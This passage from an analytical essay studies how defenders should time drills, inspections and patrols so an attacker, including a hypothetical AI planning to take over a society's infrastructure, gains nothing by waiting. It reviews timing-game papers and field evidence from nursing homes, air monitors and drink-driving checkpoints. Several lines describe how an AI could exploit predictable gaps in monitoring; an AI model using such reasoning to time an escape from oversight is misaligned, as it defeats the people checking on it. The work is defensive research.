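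A defender who can't hide the level has no use for randomness in this model. *An Attrition Game* (1967) reaches a similar conclusion in a different setting. The defender spreads a force over several levels of readiness, and the force wears down with time. This favours a late attack, but the attacker also faces a growing penalty for delay. In the solution, the defender follows a fixed plan and the attacker chooses a random time to attack. The attacker has reason to choose at random only between equally good moments, so the defender's plan must give the attacker the same prospects at every moment it might choose.

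### A blurred view

The attacker may have only a rough idea of the current level, which it might get from a staff rota or a sudden ban on leave.

Suppose that in each period the attacker gets a signal about the coin toss between 0.8 and 0.4, reading "strong" or "weak", and that the signal is right with probability q. After a "strong" signal, the attacker's estimate of readiness is

0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.4q

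The 0.62 limit applies to this estimate as it did to a level the attacker could see. The estimate reaches 0.62 at q = 0.55, so a signal that is right more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, restores the attacker's reason to wait.

| Signal is right | Attacker's expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 55% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
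| 100% | 0.57 |

A slight leak of the current level does little harm, but it is enough to break the no-wait condition. At 60 percent the attacker gains two percentage points by waiting, and at 75 percent it gains almost eight.

Weak hints can add up. If two independent signals are each right 53 percent of the time, neither alone gives the attacker a reason to wait. But when they agree, they are right 56 percent of the time, which is over the limit. A defender who checks each possible leak separately could find them all under the limit and miss their combined effect.

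With smaller swings in readiness, the attacker needs more accurate information about the current level to have a reason to wait. The critical accuracy is 60 percent for a toss between 0.7 and 0.5, and 70 percent for a toss between 0.65 and 0.55. If the toss is between 0.62 and 0.58, the attacker has no reason to wait even when they can see the current level perfectly. But smaller swings are also less help in getting readiness over a threshold that lies above the average.

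### Strikes that take time

A period of low readiness is of little use to an attacker if it ends before the attack does. Wagner's *A Decision Problem with a Deadline* (1962) studies an attacker that must get past a detection system before a fixed date. The system breaks down at random, and the defender takes a random time to repair it. The attacker knows the odds of both and can see whether the system is working. After a breakdown, the attacker must decide how long to wait before attacking, to maximize the chance that the system stays down until the attack is over. It must also consider that the system may break down again before the deadline.

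An attacker that sees the system go down may still do better to wait. Suppose half of all breakdowns last one hour, the other half last ten, and the attack takes three. If the attacker launches immediately, there is an even chance that the system will come back before the attack finishes. If it waits a little over an hour and the system is still down, it can be sure of almost nine more hours. If the system comes back, the attacker has lost only time and can wait for another breakdown. It should risk attacking immediately only near the deadline, when another breakdown is unlikely.

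Whether the attacker gains by waiting depends on how repairs work. If the chance of a repair in the next minute were always the same, however long the system had been down, the attacker would learn nothing from waiting and should attack as soon as it saw a breakdown. But most defenders fix easy faults quickly and hard ones slowly, so the attacker can infer from a long breakdown that the fault is probably a hard one.

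The longer a strike lasts, the less its outcome depends on today's level. Suppose a strike lasts n periods and its success depends on average readiness over all of them. If a fresh toss sets each period's level at 0.8 or 0.4, seeing 0.8 today raises the attacker's estimate of that average by only 0.2/n, which is within the 0.02 limit if n is at least 10. So an attacker that needs ten months to take over a society's infrastructure gains nothing by waiting for a weak month to begin, provided the levels are independent from month to month.

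### Slow and fast swings

Levels that last for a while are more realistic than monthly draws, and they change the attacker's incentives. Suppose readiness alternates between a high and a low level, switching from high to low at a constant rate λ. The attacker loses its opportunity at the hazard rate h. Its payoff from a strike is a when readiness is high and b, which is larger, when readiness is low.

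An attacker that sees the high level can strike now for a, or wait for the drop and then strike for b. The drop comes before it loses its opportunity with probability λ/(λ + h). The no-wait condition is therefore

a ≥ b × λ/(λ + h)

or, rearranged,

b/a ≤ 1 + h/λ

The payoff at low readiness can be at most 1 + h/λ times the payoff at high readiness. How quickly readiness recovers doesn't matter, because an attacker that sees the low level strikes at once.

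With a high level of 0.80 and a hazard of 0.051 (δ = 0.95), the rule gives these limits:

| Average stay at 0.80, in periods | Largest allowed b/a | Lowest level that gives no reason to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2.03 | 0.59 |
| 39 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 78 | 5.00 | 0 |

So a society can alternate visibly between 0.8 and 0.4 without giving the attacker a reason to wait, but the high level has to last about 39 periods on average, twice as long as the attacker's opportunity. Slow swings don't work against an attacker with plenty of time, because the high level has to outlast the attacker. If the hazard were 0.001 per period, as it might be for the patient AI that Yampolskiy describes, the high level would have to last 2,000 periods.

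Axelrod makes a related point in a footnote, crediting William Harris. Important events are rarer in peacetime, so if the yearly risk of losing a double agent is constant, the agent is more likely to be lost before the next one. The agent's controllers then have more reason to use the agent early, perhaps to influence what the other side spends on defence.

The same reasoning favours drawing new levels less often. With a mean of 0.6 and a fresh draw every month, the highest safe level was 0.62. If the society instead has a one in twelve chance of drawing a new level each month, the highest safe level rises to about 0.75. But if the draw always took place on 1 January, an attacker in December would be only a month away from it, and the limit would be 0.62 again. (An attacker that learns only of past changes raises further questions about their timing.)

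Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, study gains that change gradually. They object that Axelrod and Iliev treat the stakes in each period as independent of the last and leave the term "stakes" vague. They also object that Axelrod and Iliev ignore losses after an attack comes to light, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany discovered the bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. Their own model subtracts such losses. They prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink at fixed rates, the attacker should deploy its weapon immediately or never. Saklakov concludes much the same for an AI facing a future that looks like the present.

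They then let the gain follow a random walk, rising or falling by a fixed step each period with equal probability. They simulate 10,000 walks of ten steps and find when deployment would have been most valuable in each. This is usually at the end of the walk when the steps are 5, but near the beginning when they are 50. They conclude that greater uncertainty about future gains favours early deployment.

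That conclusion is doubtful. The simulation picks the best moment after the whole walk is known, which no attacker can do. The size of the losses also seems to matter more than uncertainty itself. With the paper's parameters, deploying the weapon brings later losses worth about 8.8 at the time of deployment. If a walk starts at zero, as in the paper's diagrams, steps of 5 rarely raise the gain enough to exceed these losses, so the best choice is to delay them for as long as possible. A single upward step of 50 easily exceeds them. In the paper's version of the Stuxnet case, where the gain is large from the start, larger steps have the opposite effect. Immediate deployment is always best with steps of 1, but only about 35 percent of the time with steps of 5.

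The no-wait condition gives a clearer result when readiness changes in small random steps. Suppose readiness rises or falls by 0.01 each period with equal probability, turning back whenever it reaches 0.4 or 0.8. Between those limits, the attacker expects the same payoff next period as now, so it loses by waiting because later payoffs are discounted. At 0.8, readiness can only fall, but waiting one period raises the payoff only from 0.20 to 0.21, which is worth 0.1995 now. The condition therefore holds at every level, though only barely at 0.8. Even an attacker that sees every step does best to strike immediately, for an average payoff of 0.40, compared with the 0.48 it could expect when the society drew a new level from the same range each period.

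Even steps of 0.02 would be too large, because the attacker would do better to wait when readiness is at its highest level. Weak spells also last a long time under either slow scheme. A society that alternates between readiness levels of 0.8 and 0.4, spending an average of 39 periods at each, gives the attacker no reason to wait. But half the time, a new attacker will arrive during a weak spell and can strike immediately with a 60 percent chance of success.

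## If the attacker sees only past moves, which pattern gives it nothing to wait for?

Memoryless timing gives the attacker nothing to wait for if the attacker's prospects depend only on when the next drill, inspection or retraining will come. But it usually doesn't minimize the defender's losses, and it can still leave the attacker a reason to wait when readiness changes slowly enough to forecast.

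Timing is memoryless when the intervals between events come from an exponential distribution. If events arrive at an average rate λ, the chance that the next one is more than t away is e^(−λt). Now suppose that a time s has already passed without an event. The chance that at least another t will pass is

e^(−λ(s + t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt)

and s has dropped out. An attacker that hasn't seen a drill for fifty days has exactly the same expectations as one that saw a drill this morning.

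A society that plans by the day could roll a die every morning and hold a drill on a six. Drills would come every six days on average, and the chance of a drill tomorrow would always be one in six. Other ways of randomizing the intervals don't keep that chance constant. If each interval were equally likely to be anything from one to eleven days, the average would still be six, but the chance of a drill would rise from 9 percent on the day after a drill to 100 percent after ten quiet days. An attacker that had seen no drill for several days would do well to wait for the next one and strike just afterwards.

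The die has a cost, which is that some gaps are very long. About one gap in nine lasts more than twelve days.

### Too regular and too irregular

Animals that feed with their heads down face the same problem, because they have to look up now and then for predators. Scannell, Roberts and Lazarus model the timing of these looks in *Prey scan at random to evade observant predators* (2001). Irregular looking seems bad for the prey because predators could exploit the long gaps, and a look that comes just after another adds little information. If predators attack at random moments, the prey should indeed look up at constant intervals. But this makes it an easy target for a predator that attacks as soon as an interval begins. Extremely variable intervals defeat that tactic but expose the prey to a predator that waits for a long interval.

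Suppose the prey looks up every ten seconds on average, and a predator needs five seconds to reach it and succeeds if the prey doesn't look up in that time. In the most irregular pattern below, four in five intervals between looks last 2.5 seconds and the rest last 40.

| Intervals between looks | Attack at a random moment | Attack as soon as an interval begins | Attack after six seconds without a look |
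| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10 seconds | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Exponential, average 10 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 2.5 or 40 seconds | 70% | 20% | 100% |

A predator that can choose its tactic is certain to succeed if the prey looks up at perfectly regular intervals or in the most irregular pattern, but can't do better than 61 percent against exponential intervals. If the predator always attacked at random moments, its success rate would be 11 percentage points lower against regular intervals than against exponential ones. If it always attacked at the start of an interval, the most irregular pattern would be best for the prey.

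Scannell and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model. The Poisson-like pattern (Poisson events have memoryless timing) is best only if predators can monitor how much the intervals vary, then attack at once if they vary too little or wait for a long one if they vary too much. An AI with access to several years of drill records could presumably monitor this variation and time its attack accordingly.

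The attacker can also make its own timing unpredictable. In *Changes in antipredator vigilance over time caused by a war of attrition*, Beauchamp and Ruxton simulate a predator that lies in ambush where an animal has just arrived to feed. The predator chooses its time of attack at random, and the prey randomizes as well.

Real animals may be irregular for other reasons. Beauchamp (2019), in *Can scalar timing explain variability in scanning patterns?*, suggests that they aim for fixed intervals but miss because their internal clocks are imprecise. In the field data of *How unpredictable is the individual scanning process*, the exponential fitted worst of the distributions tested.

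### Patrols that an attacker can watch

If the prey in the example knew that an attack takes five seconds, it could lower the share of attacks that succeed below 61 percent by tossing a coin every five seconds and looking up on heads. It would still look up every ten seconds on average, but every attack would span exactly one toss, whenever it began, so half of all attacks would succeed, whatever the predator had seen. That is as low as regular looking can get against a predator that sees nothing.

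Lin (2020), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, proves that a defender can, in general, leave the attacker with nothing to gain by waiting. In the model, the defender sends patrollers around a perimeter at a limited average rate. An attack takes a fixed time, and each patroller who passes during it has the same chance of noticing. The attacker knows how the defender draws up the schedule and can watch patrollers pass its chosen spot for as long as it likes.

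Noticing an attack twice is no better than noticing it once, so a patroller who passes during an attack adds less if others pass too. The defender therefore wants every attack to meet as nearly as possible the same number of patrollers. (This is the case in which the first few trained people provide most of the protection, and a steady level beats any variation.)

Suppose an attack takes an hour and the defender can send an average of 3.2 patrollers an hour. Lin's solution is to send one at a quarter past, half past and a quarter to every hour, and another on the hour with a fresh 20 percent chance each time. Any one-hour attack meets the three regular patrollers and has a 20 percent chance of meeting a fourth. The attacker can learn the regular times by watching, but this doesn't help it, because the risk is the same whenever it attacks. Lin also shows that the defender would catch no more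 attacks if the patrollers were invisible.

The next table applies Lin's formula to a case where each patroller has a 50% chance of noticing an attack. When patrollers pass at fixed intervals, the attacker begins just after one has passed.

| Average patrols per attack | Fixed intervals, attacks caught | Memoryless timing, attacks caught | Lin's pattern, attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
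| 0.1 | 0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 22% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 53% | 63% |
| 3.2 | 88% | 80% | 89% |

Memoryless timing makes watching useless in every row, but in the last row it catches fewer attacks than a plain timetable that the attacker can exploit, because some attacks meet five or six patrollers and others meet none. When attacks are very short compared with the gaps between patrols, memoryless timing is nearly optimal, and Lin shows that the best pattern converges to it as attacks get shorter. A society that inspects its systems once a month should therefore probably make the timing memoryless if it fears a strike that is over in an afternoon, but it would lose very little by inspecting on the first of every month if it fears a takeover that needs half a year.

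Lin's pattern depends on the prey knowing how long an attack takes. If the prey tosses its coin every five seconds but the predator needs only four, the predator can start just after a toss and finish before the next, so the prey never sees it. With exponential intervals, this faster predator would succeed 67 percent of the time. A defender with little idea of how an attack would unfold may therefore prefer exponential intervals, even though they are never quite the best choice.

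In *Quasi-Regular Sequences and Optimal Schedules for Security Games* (2018), Kempe, Schulman and Tamuz also arrive at nearly regular spacing. Their attacker chooses a target and how long to stay there. It gains more the longer it stays, but gets nothing if the defender arrives before it leaves. The defender has to travel between targets of different value. The paper proves that the defender has an optimal randomized schedule in which each target's longest gap between visits is at most twice its shortest.

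Fairly even gaps between visits help against an attacker that doesn't know when the last visit was. For example, if the defender visits a single target exactly every ten hours, the attacker does best to stay for five. It then has an even chance of getting away, so it expects to gain 2.5 hours' worth. If the visits are memoryless with the same average gap, the attacker does best to stay for ten hours and expects 3.7. An attacker that had seen the last visit would still expect 3.7 under memoryless timing, but could gain almost the full ten under the regular schedule.

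### When being seen is costly

Lin's result that visibility doesn't hurt the defender doesn't hold for every kind of patrol. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) studies a single patroller who protects several sites, each one step from her base. The attacker waits at one site and can see the patroller only when she is there. The patroller chooses each step at random, with fixed probabilities, and doesn't remember where she has been.

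The patroller can stop a two-period attack only if she is at her base when it begins and goes straight to the attacker's site. In the first period after she leaves that site, she is certain to be at the base, but in the second she may be at another site, from which she can't get back in time. The attacker should therefore begin in the second period of her absence.

The defender's best reply is to stay at the base for an extra period about half the time, so that the attacker can't be confident she has moved on. This wastes much of her time. With ten sites, she stops only 2.6 percent of attacks. If the attacker couldn't see her, she could visit a random site every other period and stop 10 percent. The ratio of the second rate to the first approaches four as the number of sites grows.

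The penalty depends heavily on details such as the length of the attack. If the attack lasts three periods instead of two, the patroller should never linger at the base. With ten sites, she again stops 10 percent of attacks, no matter how long the attacker waits after she leaves.

Alpern and colleagues compare their result with Lin's and conclude that the effect of a uniform depends on whether patrollers follow fixed paths or unpredictable ones. Lin's patrollers all follow the same circuit, and only their departure times vary. In the star-shaped model, an attacker who sees the patroller leave knows where she is, at least for a period. Alpern and colleagues suspect that real patrollers wear uniforms to deter attacks altogether, a possibility their model leaves out.

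### FlipIt

Unlike in patrol games, where the attacker can watch without penalty, the attacker in *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) learns about the defender only by moving. Two players compete for a resource such as a password, which a thief can steal and the owner can reset. Whoever moved last controls it, and neither player sees the other move. Each move carries a fixed penalty, and a player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average penalty over time. *FlipIt* models repeated takeovers, so it fits a single irreversible strike only loosely, but it clearly separates the effects of timing and information.

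Suppose first that neither player learns anything during the game. If both draw the intervals between their moves independently from a fixed distribution, van Dijk and colleagues prove that constant intervals with a random starting point are better than any other pattern with the same average rate, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. If the owner resets the password exactly every 30 days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. If the resets are memoryless and average 30 days apart, the thief can use it for 30 days on average.

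If the attacker learns, each time it moves, exactly when the defender last moved, it can predict all the defender's later moves on a regular schedule from one observation and take over immediately after each. The defender can prevent this only by moving so often that attacking brings a net loss. If the intervals between the defender's moves are exponentially distributed, knowing when the last move happened doesn't help the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker should then move at constant intervals of its own, or drop out if the defender moves often enough.

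Exponential intervals lower the defender's benefit against an attacker that gets no feedback. Suppose each move by either player cancels out the value of five time units of control. If the attacker knows only the defender's rate, a defender who plays regularly can move slightly more often than once every ten units. The attacker would then hold the resource for less than five units per move on average, so it gives up, and the defender is left with a benefit of 0.50. Against an attacker that learns the last move, the regular defender can do no better than 0. A defender who uses exponential intervals gets 0.13 against either attacker.

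A defender who moves at exponentially distributed intervals loses nothing by being observed, but is still much worse off than an unobserved defender who moves at regular intervals. Making information useless to the attacker is a separate aim from limiting the damage, and pursuing either can hinder the other.

Even against an attacker that learns the last move, a defender can do better than exponential intervals. Van Dijk and colleagues also simulate a defender who waits a fixed time after each move, then a further, exponentially distributed time. This raises the defender's benefit by 15 to 140 percent, depending on the relative cost of moves. For example, if a move costs the attacker twice as much as it costs the defender, exponential timing makes the attacker drop out at an average of one move every 10 units. With the fixed delay added, one move every 18 units is enough, and the defender's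 benefit rises from 0.50 to 0.72.

The attacker can use the delay, since the defender never moves twice within 12 units. But the attacker has to spend 10 on a move of its own to find out when the defender last moved, and by then part of the safe period has usually passed. If the attacker could see the defender's moves without spending anything, it could act just after each one and hold the resource for 18 units while spending only 10, so the fixed delay would help it. Van Dijk and colleagues found these settings by searching a grid of values, and they leave open which pattern is best overall.

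In FlipIt, control in the distant future is also worth as much as control today. In *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues add a discount factor for each player and find that periodic strategies are then no longer necessarily optimal. The survival factor δ is a discount factor of this kind, so a result proved for undiscounted FlipIt may not carry over to an attacker that fears losing its opportunity.

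### When a fixed timetable is better

Some attackers see every defensive move as it happens. A thief who reads someone's email every day will notice a new password the next time they log in. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags model this case in *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game* and find that the defender should move at constant intervals.

In the model of Laszka and colleagues, an attack takes a random, exponentially distributed time to succeed, and it fails if the defender moves first. Starting an attack reduces the attacker's payoff once, and the payoff then grows for as long as the attacker keeps control. Laszka and colleagues prove that against a defender who moves at regular intervals, the attacker should start immediately after the defender moves or not attack at all, because waiting only uses up time it could have spent in control.

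For example, suppose an attack takes ten days on average and the defender resets the system every 20 days. An attacker that starts at once can expect to control the system for 11.4 of the 20 days. If it waits five days first, it can expect only 7.2. With a reset every five days, an attacker that starts at once can expect about one day of control, and it will stay away if that doesn't justify an attack.

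Unpredictable resets would only help such an attacker. The best time to start is just after the last reset, which the attacker can see, so it doesn't need to predict the next one. Long intervals also help it more than short ones hurt it. If the defender chose between 10-day and 30-day intervals by coin toss, the attacker would be in control for an average of 12.1 days per interval, compared with 11.4 if every interval were 20 days. With exponential intervals averaging 20 days, it would be in control for 13.3.

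The random length of the attack matters here. If every attack took exactly 15 days, an attacker that started just after a reset would always succeed against a 20-day timetable and keep control for five days. Setting each interval to 10 or 30 days by coin toss would stop half of these attacks, but the other half would keep control for 15 days, so the average time in control would still go up.

*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general condition for attacking at once. It extends FlipIt so that attacks take time and attackers learn, which tends to make a second attack succeed faster than the first. The defender can take the resource back or, at a higher cost, also change the system, which cancels any attack under way and makes what the attacker has learned useless. If an attack is always more likely to succeed sooner after it starts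 than later, an attacker without control should start one immediately. Exponentially distributed attack times meet this condition, but attacks that need a minimum period of preparation don't.

The economists Ball and Knoepfle study a similar question about inspecting workers in *Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?* (2023). In their model, an employer wants someone to work hard on a long project that will end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Inspections are costly, and the employer fires the worker if one reveals shirking. Ball and Knoepfle find that periodic inspections are best if effort mainly brings breakthroughs forward, and random ones are best if effort mainly delays breakdowns. What the effort achieves determines whether the worker would rather face punishment on a known date or a random one. People who maintain a fallback are mostly there to prevent breakdowns, so under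 this model random inspections would probably work better for them.

### Forecasting from old news

All these models deal with when an event will come. Readiness also has a level between events, and an attacker that knows the past moves may be able to work out the current level and where it is going.

In the earlier example, a society's readiness is 0.80 after training and falls by 0.03 each period. If it trains at random instead of on a timetable, with a one in eleven chance each period, it still trains as often on average. The timing is memoryless, so an attacker can't predict the next training round. But an attacker that knows when the last round took place also knows how far skills have faded since.

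A strike just after a training round is worth 0.20 to the attacker. Waiting until the society has gone five periods in a row without training, when readiness has fallen to 0.65, is worth 0.25 with δ = 0.95. Under the timetable, waiting for the low point was worth 0.30, so random training halves the gain from waiting but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the society would have to train with a probability of about 65 percent in every period, or hide when the last round took place.

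The same thing happens if readiness jumps between two levels instead of drifting. Suppose the levels are 0.8 and 0.4, and in each period readiness has a 90 percent chance of staying where it was. The attacker can't see the current level but knows it was high last period. The chance that it is still high is 90 percent, so expected readiness is 0.76 and a strike is worth 0.24. Next period, the chance of a high level falls to 82 percent and expected readiness to 0.728. A strike is then worth 0.272, or about 0.26 after discounting, so the attacker should wait.

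These jumps are also memoryless, because the chance of a drop is 10 percent in every period, however long readiness has been high. The attacker still has a reason to wait, because a level known to have been high recently can only stay the same or get worse for the defender.

If the attacker keeps learning each readiness level one period late, it can wait for news of a low level. Readiness will probably still be low when the news arrives, so a strike will be worth 0.56. If the starting level is high, this plan is worth 0.37, compared with 0.24 for striking immediately.

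Older news is less useful. If the attacker knows only that readiness was high L periods ago, a strike is worth 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8^L. The no-wait condition then requires

0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8^L ≥ 0.95 × (0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8^(L + 1))

which holds if L is at least 4. It makes no difference if the attacker receives fresh news every period, as long as the news is always four periods old. So the society doesn't have to keep its readiness secret for ever. How long it does have to depends on how often the level changes:

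| Chance of staying at the same level each period | Periods for which the level must stay secret |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 2 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 95% | 4 |
| 97% | 2 |
| 98% | 0 |

If the readiness level has a 50 percent chance of staying the same each period, last period's level doesn't help predict this one. A higher chance makes knowledge of past levels useful for longer, up to a point. But at 98 percent, a high level lasts 50 periods on average, long enough that even an attacker that sees the current level has no reason to wait.

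A more patient attacker can exploit older information. If δ = 0.99 and the readiness level has a 90 percent chance of staying the same each period, the government has to keep it secret for 11 periods instead of four. A government that reviewed its readiness every month would have to wait 11 months before publishing each result.

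## Do real opponents exploit predictable gaps?

Nursing homes, restaurants, polluters and drunk drivers all take advantage when they can predict where or when someone will check on them. Most of the measured effects are small, though, and all of these opponents had more than one chance to act.

### Nursing homes between inspections

US law requires state agencies to inspect every nursing home at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. The inspectors arrive unannounced, but a home can make a good guess at when they will come. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, find that 74 percent of inspections happen between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. If the chance of an inspection were the same every week, with the same average rate, only about 15 percent would happen in that period.

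Gandhi and colleagues built an index of each home's effort from daily payroll records for 2017 to 2019, and added how rarely the home restrained its patients or gave them antipsychotic drugs. They then compared each home with itself at different points between inspections. Staffing jumps for about four days when the inspectors arrive. For the next 20 weeks or so, inspectors may return to see whether the home has fixed its faults, and effort stays above its usual level but declines. It is then flat until the chance of a new inspection starts to climb, at about week 35, and rises along with that chance. (The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patients' organisation, describes a study by Chen and Dillender that found a faster return, with homes going back to their old staffing levels as soon as an inspection ended.)

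Patient survival follows the same pattern. In Medicare records for 2013 to 2019, a one-standard-deviation increase in effort is associated with 5.4 percent fewer deaths. Effort rises by only about 0.15 standard deviations between the quiet middle of the cycle and its end, so the difference in deaths is roughly 0.8 percent.

Gandhi and colleagues checked whether homes might get the same result by admitting healthier patients when they expect an inspection. They predicted each patient's survival from age, diagnoses and other facts recorded before admission, and the predictions hardly change over the inspection cycle. They also find that effort rises sooner in states with shorter cycles, which makes it more likely that homes are responding to the risk of an inspection. For-profit homes respond more strongly than non-profit ones.

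Effort rises quickly as the weekly chance of an inspection goes from almost nothing to a few percent, and then levels off. A home that faces a constant risk of 2 percent a week therefore makes more effort on average than one that faces no risk for most of the year and a high risk at the end. With a response of this shape, a steady risk produces more effort than a varying risk with the same average. Keeping the risk steady requires memoryless timing, in which the chance of an inspection each week is the same no matter how long ago the last one was.

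Gandhi and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and used it to simulate other timetables with the same number of inspections.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly every 53 weeks | 771 |
| As now | 886 |
| Same chance every week | 978 |

Unpredictable inspection timing saves 92 more lives a year than the present system, about as many as a 10 percent increase in nursing home inspections would. An earlier version of the paper, by Gandhi and colleagues in November 2025, put the equivalent increase at 12 percent. Unpredictable timing also leaves regulators knowing slightly less about the homes, because some go a long time without an inspection.

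One of the paper's claims looks too strong. Gandhi and colleagues write that extra inspections are 50 percent more effective at saving lives when their timing is unpredictable. But by their own figures, a 25 percent increase in inspections saves 226 more lives with the present timing and 247 with unpredictable timing, which is only 9 percent better. The 50 percent seems to include the lives saved by the switch to unpredictable timing itself.

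The gain of 92 lives is also simulated, based on how homes behave under the present system. Trying out random inspections would probably require a change in the law. If the chance of an inspection were the same every week and the average gap stayed at 53 weeks, about 29 percent of gaps would exceed the legal limit of 15 months, and 14 percent would last more than two years. A regulator could cap the gaps at 15 months, but homes would then know an inspection was close as the limit approached.

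Nursing homes exploit the quiet period after an inspection much less than they could. Their effort doesn't collapse, even though another routine inspection is very unlikely for more than half a year. In the model, this is largely because changing staffing levels quickly is expensive. An attacker that only has to choose a date doesn't have that expense.

### Kitchens and air monitors

A shorter warning can also matter. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) studies food-safety inspections in Los Angeles County, where hotels, grocery stores and food courts often contain several separate kitchens. Inspectors visit only one of these kitchens on some days and several on others. When they visit several, staff in the later kitchens may hear that an inspector is in the building.

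Makofske compares 1,913 kitchens with themselves on both kinds of day, using 9,545 inspections between October 2015 and March 2018. When a kitchen received the only inspection in its building, inspectors found more of every kind of violation:

| Outcome | Increase when the kitchen is the only one inspected |
| --- | --- |
| All violations | 7.75% |
| Critical violations | 12.24% |
| Major critical violations | 16.27% |
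| Points deducted | 9.10% |

The increase in major critical violations, the most serious kind, is about one more for every 36 inspections. The true effect of a warning is probably larger, because the first kitchen an inspector visits gets no warning, and the records don't give the order of the visits. But an inspector with several kitchens to visit might look less carefully at each, which would also reduce the number of violations found, and the study can't easily separate this from the effect of a warning.

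Polluters near some American air-quality monitors have much better information than this, because the monitors operate only one day in six, on a fixed cycle. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, uses satellite readings to show that the air is significantly worse on the other five days. Polluters seem to cut back on monitored days, especially when their city is in danger of breaking federal limits. Cities also issue more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may be helping to coordinate the cuts.

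The difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days is small, at 1.6 percent, according to an extract from The Economist reproduced in Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon*. The extract also reports that when monitoring stations closed, pollution on their former monitoring days promptly rose to match the other days, which is good evidence that the schedule caused the difference. Many sources of pollution, such as ordinary traffic, presumably can't shift their emissions to unmonitored days.

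In a September 2025 report, the Environmental Protection Agency found a larger difference at monitors that run every third day. According to Oil & Gas Watch, soot was 9 percent higher when these monitors were off. The agency publishes the schedule online and warns in the report that operators could time their emissions around it, though it found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

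### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

The Rajasthan police experiment discussed earlier is the only one of these studies in which researchers assigned the enforcement pattern at random. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Local police chiefs first named the three best places in their area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned 75 stations to hold checkpoints at the best of the three, on the best day of the week, and 72 to rotate among all three on random days. The other 76 served as controls. Stations in both treatment groups held one to three checkpoints a week, always from 7 to 10 p.m.

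| Checkpoints | Night accidents | Night deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 8% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Rotating | 35% fewer | 36% fewer |

These figures cover the campaign and the 90 days after it. Only the fall in accidents at the rotating stations is clearly distinguishable from chance. The rotating stations also did clearly better than the fixed ones on accidents, but the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance. The 17 percent reduction in accidents and 25 percent reduction in deaths given earlier for this experiment are averages over all the stations with checkpoints. The paper's abstract attributes them to rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section does not. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network that supported the trial, gives reductions of 29 and 30 percent for the rotating stations.

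Drivers learned quickly where the fixed checkpoints were. On average, a checkpoint caught about 1.3 drunk drivers a night, counting cars and motorcycles. At fixed locations, each extra checkpoint per week lowered the nightly catch by about 0.5, and the catch fell by about another 0.1 with each passing week. The catch hardly declined at rotating locations. Since accidents didn't clearly fall around the fixed checkpoints, drunk drivers were probably taking other routes rather than driving drunk less often.

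Some drivers may have changed their hours too. Daytime accidents rose by about 6 percent in the areas with rotating checkpoints. That increase could be due to chance, but if it is real, it cancels nearly half of the reduction in nighttime accidents.

After the campaign, the police held one last check in each area, at the second-best location. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers than in the control areas. In the fixed areas, where the police had never checked that road, they caught 32 percent fewer, although a difference of that size could be chance. If drivers had been using the second road to avoid the main one, the catch there would probably have been larger than in the control areas. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who had seen a checkpoint on the main road expected another on the second road, which would mean that they avoided a gap they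 could have used.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the rotating stations were unpredictable and also covered three roads, while the fixed ones covered only one. No station tried a published rota with each road on its own day of the week, so we can't tell whether that would have worked just as well or whether drivers would have learned it within a month. Stations also carried out only about 63 percent of the checkpoints that the researchers monitored, so the results reflect imperfect versions of both strategies.

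### Birds and mammals

The evidence from animals is mixed. Blue tits at a peanut feeder look up more often as predation risk rises, and the intervals between looks change from fairly regular to nearly exponentially distributed. The intervals never drop below half a second, which is how long a bird needs to extract a piece of peanut. When researchers ground the peanuts into smaller pieces, the birds could look up at random. This fits the Scannell model, in which irregular looking is worthwhile only if predators would exploit a pattern.

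Larger animals don't seem to behave this way. Pays, Blomberg and colleagues (2009), in *How unpredictable is the individual scanning process in socially foraging mammals?*, studied waterbuck, eastern grey kangaroos and European roe deer. The exponential distribution fit the intervals between the animals' looks worst, and in all three species a long interval tended to follow another long one. A predator that had just watched an animal feed for a long time without looking up could therefore expect another good opportunity. The waterbuck faced considerable danger from predators, so a lack of danger can't be the whole explanation.

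Pays and colleagues point out that animals in groups often synchronize their looks, which could produce these patterns. Some regularity in an animal's own looks may also be less risky in a group, because others are watching for danger too. Both studies recorded how the prey behaved, not how often attacks succeeded, so they can't show whether real predators wait for a long interval.

### Random patrols at an airport and in harbours

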